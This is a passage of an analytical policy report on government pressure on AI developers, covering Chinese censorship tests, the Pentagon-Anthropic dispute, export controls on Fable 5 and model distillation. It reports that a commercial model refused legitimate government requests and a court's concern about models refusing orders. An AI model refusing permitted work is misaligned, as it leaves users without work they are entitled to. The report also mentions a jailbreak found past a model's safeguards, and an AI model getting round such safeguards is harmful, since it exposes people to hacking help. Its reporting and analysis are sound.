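| Public pressure | Removal of an embarrassing answer | Anyone can ask the chatbot again |

### China's tests

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". They don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public. The Measures are binding, and separate technical documents explain how to comply, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Developers must register a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had been registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia.

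In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the current tests as a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, which took effect that November. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

The controls begin with the training data. Before collecting text from a website or dataset, the developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer can't use any of the source, including the acceptable material. The developer must then filter what it collects. During training, it must treat the safety of the answers as a main measure of their quality, and it may train the model on a bank of risky test questions.

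At least 90% of the finished model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination and invasion of privacy. The rule applies to the model's raw output, so a developer can't pass by adding a filter to a model that fails. This gives developers a strong reason to build the censorship into the weights.

Two further tests concern refusals. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, each uses 300 questions sampled from a bank of at least 500. In one test, the model must refuse at least 285 forbidden questions; in the other, it may refuse no more than 15 legitimate ones. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions falls short of the 95% target, but would still pass about one random test in ten.

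The limit on refusals means a developer can't have its model refuse every political question. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the 2024 technical document that preceded the standard (available through AGORA), requires a model to answer some questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. The model therefore has to learn acceptable answers as well as refusals. A developer can have another model write those answers, as DeepSeek apparently did with Claude.

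It is unclear how strictly officials apply these rules. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that they can enforce its tougher parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

### The effect on Chinese models' answers

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) compares how models from China and elsewhere answered 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions. It should have stayed about the same if the Chinese models were simply weaker or built for a different market, so the narrowing is good evidence that censorship explains much of the gap.

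CEIAS summarises the study's refusal rates as 30 to 60% for Chinese models and 0 to 3% for Western ones. The range for Chinese models may be too narrow, because JadeGate's blog post *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)* lists the results for questions in Chinese as about 60% for Baichuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Baidu's Ernie and 10% for Zhipu's ChatGLM. These companies all operate under the same national rules, so a sixfold difference suggests they have considerable freedom in how to comply.

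The blog also gives results for newer models on another test, ChinaBench, where DeepSeek V3.2 refused 92% of questions, Kimi K2.5 82% and a Qwen3 model 58%. DeepSeek's figure is far above its 36% in Pan and Xu's study. Its models may have become stricter, as the blog claims, or ChinaBench's questions may be more provocative.

Counting refusals doesn't detect answers that are fluent but slanted. CEIAS asked Chinese models about politics, human rights and foreign affairs in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, regardless of the country's relations with China. Across the ten most affected topics, the share of answers with substantial party framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. Content rules can't fully explain that rise, because Waight and colleagues found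 that American models' answers are also more favourable to Beijing in Chinese.

The censorship persists in downloaded weights, at least for DeepSeek-R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan's sovereignty, cites work by Naseh and colleagues comparing DeepSeek's online service with copies people run themselves. R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. A filter on DeepSeek's servers couldn't censor copies run elsewhere, so the behaviour probably comes from training. In early 2025, the American search company Perplexity tried to train it out in a version of R1 called R1 1776.

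China's domestic rules can therefore shape answers for users abroad who never send a request to a Chinese server. A foreign company that builds on such a model may inherit the slant without knowing it.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The United States has no comparable test for public chatbots, but the federal government can set conditions for the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under the second principle, developers also must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model unless the user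 asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's main example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Google had paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people over similar errors in early 2024. Supporters of the order can fairly argue that a public agency needs accurate output and shouldn't pay for a supplier's hidden political preferences. But the order names one side's ideas as the leading example of dogma, so a developer that wants to keep its contracts might bias its models toward the other side and call the result neutral.

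Developers comply mostly by disclosing information, such as system instructions, specifications or test results, and the order tells officials to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. The White House budget office's guidance of December 2025 told agencies to ask for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and for a way for users to report bad answers. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a pass rate like China's. The penalty is that an agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

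The order doesn't regulate what a company sells to the public, but maintaining a separate model for the government is expensive, so a developer may prefer to change the model everyone uses.

State attorneys general have directly targeted the public versions of models. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that such answers could mislead consumers under state law. This is a weak use of consumer protection law, since a ranking of presidents is an opinion with no correct answer. That December, dozens of attorneys general from both parties asked AI companies to stop chatbots from flattering users or encouraging their delusions. Their request concerns how models treat vulnerable people, and a developer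 could meet it without taking a political side.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about permitted uses of Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department later used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

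In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, which were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would label it a danger to national security and shut it out of military work, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on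 use.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that needed time to switch up to six months. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and formally designated it a supply chain risk a few days later.

#### Each side's case

The department argues that the military answers to elected leaders and the law, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed making officials call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is right, it could be a serious problem in an emergency. Michael also warned that Claude was a "black box" that a hostile supplier might disable or alter during a war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, took the department's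 side in court. Its senior fellow Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic. It also said that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a requirement that surveillance be lawful is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the department could simply decline to buy Claude.

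With its last point, Anthropic answers much of the department's case. The military can insist on a supplier that accepts its terms, but declining them doesn't make a supplier a saboteur. The department has the stronger argument about who should decide. Congress and the courts should set the limits on domestic surveillance. A company's terms are a poor substitute because the company can change them or lose the contract to a competitor that has no such terms.

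#### Two courts, two answers

The case split because Hegseth had used two statutes, a defence procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the law firm Jones Walker, challenges under the first go to a district court, while challenges under the second go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first in San Francisco on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and stretched a law meant to counter sabotage by adversaries. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed systems. Lin also cited an email the department sent on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei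 "we are very close here" about a possible contract. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

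The judges seem to have had different dangers in mind. Lin's order deals mainly with deliberate interference, and the evidence there strongly favours Anthropic, which can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Katsas's worry also covers a model that refuses an order because of how Anthropic trained it, which would require no remote access. The worry has some basis, because in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. But the department tests each Claude model before using it, and any other developer's model could fail in the same way, so this is a better reason to test all suppliers' models carefully than to single out one supplier.

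Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. Lin's decision struck down the first designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The second designation remains, so the department can still exclude Claude from procurement covered by the second law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic warns in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

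### India, Turkey and censorship by proxy

Outside China and the United States, some of the clearest government demands followed particular model answers. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated a reply stating that some experts had described Indian prime minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem. About a week later, the government told platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models to Indians. After the industry protested, it dropped that requirement within about two weeks and asked for warning labels instead.

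In July 2025, a court in Ankara ordered X to block some of Grok's replies after the chatbot generated insults about President Erdoğan, and Turkish prosecutors opened an investigation. An order like this can remove posts without changing the model, which could generate the same insults again. To avoid further legal action, a developer has to add a filter or retrain the model.

Companies may end up applying such restrictions more widely than any government asked. Fortune (2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board's researchers gave ten commercial models identical political requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Turkey and Thailand, and five with more permissive laws. They sent all the requests from Australia. American models sometimes behaved as though the restrictive laws applied to users outside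 those countries, which the Board calls "censorship-by-proxy". The tests can't show whether the developers intended this, since a model could also learn it from text written by people who live under those laws.

### Capability, reach or dependence?

Public reach best explains governments' demands about the opinions models express. China's standard is aimed primarily at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it sets no capability threshold. A mediocre public chatbot has to meet it, while a far better model used only by a company's own engineers does not. Missouri, India and Turkey all acted in response to answers from products with very large audiences. The federal neutrality order is a partial exception because it covers any language model an agency buys, whether or not the public uses it.

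Capability and dependence both mattered in the Pentagon dispute. Claude's abilities got it into classified systems, and by Michael's account the Pentagon had made the mistake of being "solely reliant on one model", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). That dependence gave officials a reason to care about Anthropic's terms. But the January order covered every AI supplier, regardless of how capable its models were, and the penalty fell on the company that refused. The appeals court also describes Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, in an earlier order extracted in the legal blog post *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

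Greater capability can also protect a developer that refuses. Suppose a model is worth $T$ to the state, the best alternative is worth $A$, switching costs $K$, and the state puts a value of $B$ on enforcing its terms. Excluding the developer makes sense only if

$$B > (T - A) + K$$

Suppose a model is worth 100 to a state, the alternative is worth 90 and switching costs are 15. The state then loses 25 by excluding the developer, so a government that values enforcement at 30 will go ahead. If the developer then releases a model worth 130, the loss rises to 55 and the same government should hold back.

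Events in 2026 partly fit this. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and by September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to them. Michael added that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, though he had an incentive to say the switch was going well. Claude Mythos was harder to replace. The NSA and NASA reportedly began using it in April, within weeks of the attempted ban, and *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) describes strong demand for it among agencies in June.

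The protection was incomplete. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Evidently, either the government was willing to give up some of the capability it wanted, or its agencies disagreed about the model's value.

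## Governments controlling who may use a model

A government can decide who may use a model without changing the model's answers. It can test the model before release, reserve early use for its own agencies, ask the developer to start with a few approved customers, or restrict exports. The United States did all four in 2026, and one export order took Anthropic's most capable public model offline for 18 days.

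### The training-compute threshold

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which put model weights under export control for the first time. The rule sorted countries into three tiers (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and the rest faced caps on imported computing power.

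The control on weights covered only closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and some allied countries could still send these weights anywhere not under an arms embargo.

Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to JD Supra. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) instead describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, but on either account the control on weights never took practical effect.

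Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it in advance and an auditor can check it, whereas nobody can test a model's capability until the model exists. The trouble is that developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If so, matching what took $10^{26}$ operations in January 2025 would take, $t$ months later, only

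$$10^{26} \times 2^{-t/8}$$

operations. That is about $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, and $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ by December. The threshold would have had to fall by more than three-quarters in 17 months just to keep covering the same capability.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Loss reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses, which is why a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks it is much better than compute alone. But Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code, among other things. Epoch AI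 finds that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the speedup roughly coincides with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss could therefore miss a jump in hacking ability too.

### Testing before release

Governments can instead test models for the dangerous ability itself. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work.

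Official tests can show a capability growing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite results that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt.

The result of a capability test depends on how much computing power the tester allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the usual caps lets AI agents solve harder tasks. A government that tests a model with a small compute budget may therefore underestimate what a foreign intelligence service could do with a large budget.

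Model testing in the United States has been voluntary. On 2 June 2026, an executive order set up a process for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, eight days after the order, Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

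By then, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of hacking help.

### How Fable 5 came under export control

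Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the model as significantly more capable than earlier releases. Anthropic offered a companion model, Mythos 5, only to approved organisations. Within three days, the US government had placed both models under export control.

Researchers had apparently found a way round Fable's safeguards, and an American company took the finding to senior officials, according to press accounts that Mayer Brown summarises. The fear was that anyone could now use the model to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded on its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that no such review was required, S&P Global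 (2026) reports.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a new licence requirement on a single company in confidence. The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic received it at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had roughly 90 minutes to comply (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

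Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably treat the episode as a precedent for controlling access to a running model. The letter left Americans free to use Fable and allowed Anthropic to apply for licences, so it was not a ban. Anthropic complied by shutting the model down worldwide, although a 90-minute deadline left it little choice. The letter was also oddly broad. Harvard Law Review notes that it cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet applied it to every foreign national, even citizens of allied countries.

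Little public evidence supports the letter, which gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said officials had described only one technique, and only verbally. It understood the technique to be asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and the company found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, and the government may have known more than it shared. But if Anthropic's account is complete, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from another American model.

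#### Is using a model an export?

American export rules restrict the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner. A customer who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call the model's answer a release. Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill now in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think the department lacks that power today.

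The government could reply that distillation changes this, because a customer who can extract a model's capability through its answers has received some of the technology. Harvard Law Review is unpersuaded, because engineers can, with much work, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rules don't treat showing the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal authority plausible, though he calls the facts murky.

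A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, while the case was still pending. The letter is therefore a precedent for what officials are willing to do, but we can infer little from it about what a court would allow.

### Who got Mythos back first

Access returned in stages, and on 26 June a second letter let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks" and decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. The letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases for both models.

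Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The model it had kept from the public therefore returned before its public model did, presumably because officials could vet a short list of users. American agencies had an advantage from the start, since the NSA and NASA had reportedly been using an earlier version of Mythos since April. Allied countries had also been using Anthropic's models, and Axios reports that losing access held back their cyber capabilities.

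The remaining controls ended on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Users began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable returned with tighter safeguards.

On 26 June, a second developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The request was a gentler method than the letter, but it suggests that the government was worried about a class of models and not just one company. This counts against the idea that the letter was part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

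No binding system of review has followed. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. A bill would go further by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

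### The cryptography findings

The US government learned of a more serious capability from the developers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

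The first official act came three days before that statement, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. In the advisory, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency credited disclosures by frontier AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call. British officials confirmed that the discovery existed, and agencies in Britain and Australia also urged a faster switch, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

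On the same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts unsure how bad the problem was. Anthropic's announcement two days earlier of a separate, theoretical attack on the newer post-quantum standards added to the confusion. Independent cryptographers called that attack impractical.

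The two official messages are compatible, because spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. If messages must stay secret for $s$ years and the switch takes $m$ years, the last message sent under the old system is safe only if a practical attack is more than

$$s + m$$

years away. For diplomatic cables that stay sensitive for ten years, on a network that takes two years to convert, that means twelve years. Few people would now bet on twelve years, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

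Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and tightened security around their most capable models. They have good reason to, because foreign intelligence services now know that two American companies have a way to weaken encryption in current use. Gekker and colleagues warned that public statements about strategic AI can advertise its value. This is a clear example, but the government could hardly have persuaded people to replace their encryption without explaining why.

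### Which acts name a capability

The most direct evidence that governments respond when a model crosses a capability threshold would be an official act for which a government cites that capability as the reason.

| Official act | Basis given in the document | Reason reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | At least $10^{26}$ training operations | None needed |
| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | National security, without details | Hacking ability exposed by a jailbreak |
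| Letter on Mythos 5, 26 June 2026 | Progress in talks with Anthropic, and adequate safeguards against diversion | None |
| NSA advisory, 2 December 2026 | Discoveries that affect some cryptography in use | Two companies made them while testing unreleased models |

The NSA's advisory is the only close example. It is good evidence of a threshold, since officials changed their advice after AI companies reported something new, but the advice is for people to replace their encryption, and it doesn't restrict any model.

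The reason for the June letter is less clear, but officials seem to have reacted to a dangerous ability that anyone might be able to reach, which makes availability as important as capability. The letter came three days after the release of a much stronger model, so it looks like a reaction to capability. But Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations since April because of its hacking ability, and the Commerce Department hadn't required licences for that. In June, a model of this class went on public release and someone reported a way past its safeguards.

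### The case for controls, and what allies lose

The best argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If defenders get such a tool a few months before attackers do, they can repair many of the flaws first. Mayer Brown has doubts about the law but accepts that the government had a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in law.

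A control on one model can delay access to its capabilities but can't prevent it for good. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) assumes that other frontier models are no more than a few months behind, and the best open-weight models trail by about half a year in cybersecurity. While the control lasts, it also takes the model away from foreign defenders, who are meant to use the delay. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite a similar argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

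Controls also reduce sales. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked how the new use of export law would affect American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and cite the Peterson Institute's argument that ad hoc controls could help China.

US allies have few alternatives to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in American or Chinese hands, and that no other country has a model ranked in the top 50. Buying an American model through a different cloud company doesn't help, because the June order applied to Anthropic itself and so cut off access on every platform at once. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. In India, Kohli's *The AI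 Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (2026) used the shutdown to argue for domestic models.

An order like this does more to push allies towards Chinese models when the American lead is small. Suppose an ally's cyber defenders get a value of 100 a year from an American model and would get 70 from an open-weight model on their own computers. An 18-day cut-off every year would reduce the American model's value to about 95, so they should stay with it unless each cut-off also does more than 25 in damage, for instance by coming in the middle of an attack. If the open-weight model's value rises to 90, they should leave if the damage is more than about 5.

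Woodward and Rogoyski find a close parallel in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski also recall that American controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software. The same applies to open-weight models, but the government has shown it can switch off closed ones within hours.

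Few US allies can build their own competitive AI model, since one costs billions of dollars and the price keeps rising. Most therefore depend on foreign models, and the supplier's government can use that dependence as leverage. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to run open-weight models on domestic computers for their most sensitive work, which they think would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Access to open-weight models could also be restricted, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend keeping lawfully obtained copies of the weights, which no government can revoke remotely, along with the computers to run them.

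## Does the pressure rise with capability?

The cleanest test of the five predictions would be to change only a model's capability and watch what outsiders do. Nobody can run that experiment, but one distillation campaign came close.

### The MiniMax switch

Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. Little else about the campaign can have changed overnight, since MiniMax presumably had the same accounts, resellers and models of its own as the day before. The new model was also far less popular than the older ones, so neither popularity nor ease of access explains the choice.

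MiniMax's switch to the new model doesn't show whether absolute capability or capability lead attracted it, because the model's score and its lead over MiniMax's own models rose by the same number of points that day. Anthropic also didn't name the model. It may have been Claude Opus 4.6, which scores five points above Opus 4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But if the campaign was already running in October 2025, it may have been Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that scores four points below Sonnet 4.5, which came out two weeks before it. In that case, MiniMax was looking for a lower price.

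The speed of the switch doesn't show a strong preference either. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the American agencies take the speed as evidence that MiniMax was monitoring releases and had its infrastructure ready. If rerouting takes a few hours and costs almost nothing, even a small expected gain justifies it. MiniMax also left more than half its traffic where it was, and Anthropic doesn't report that the total grew.

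Detection also tends to skew the evidence towards campaigns that follow new releases. CNAS lists rapid pivots to newly released models among the signals that providers can use to recognise distillation, so a distiller that stays with an old model is harder to spot.

MiniMax was also choosing among one company's models, so its choice doesn't explain why it was using Claude rather than GPT. Zhipu gave up a stronger model, Claude Fable, because of its safeguards, which is evidence against the pressure rising with capability.

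### The models on the agencies' list

The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI allows a broader comparison because it names the models that each company used. The table lists these models with release dates and scores from Epoch AI, and the fourth column shows how far each model was behind the best one available when it came out. The table omits names too vague to match to one release, such as "Claude Opus", and four specialised coding and image models that have no score.

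| Model | Released | Score | Points behind the best | Said to have used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | None | Unknown | Moonshot |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 0 | DeepSeek |
| Gemini 1 (Pro) | December 2023 | 116.9 | 9.3 | MiniMax |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 0 | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 126.9 | 3.1 | Moonshot |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 0.9 | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
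| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 0 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 140.8 | 6.2 | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 142.3 | 4.7 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 | DeepSeek |
| GPT-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | 10.7 | Moonshot |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | 3.1 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun |
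| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 0 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 145.9 | 4.1 | StepFun |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 3.1 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0 | Moonshot, StepFun |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 143.0 | 7.3 | StepFun |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 0.7 | StepFun |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 0 | MiniMax |
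| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 3.1 | StepFun |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 1.8 | StepFun |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 3.0 | Z.AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 4.0 | Z.AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0 | Moonshot |

The agencies' list doesn't clearly show a preference for capability. Of the 23 listed models with a score, 19 were within five points of the best when they came out, but so is most of what American companies sell. The models missing from the list are stronger evidence against such a preference. Epoch AI counts 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and only five of them are listed. The other eight, from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, are all OpenAI models. A distiller that wanted the highest score available would have gone to those first. They may have been too expensive or their reasoning too well hidden,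 or the list may be incomplete.

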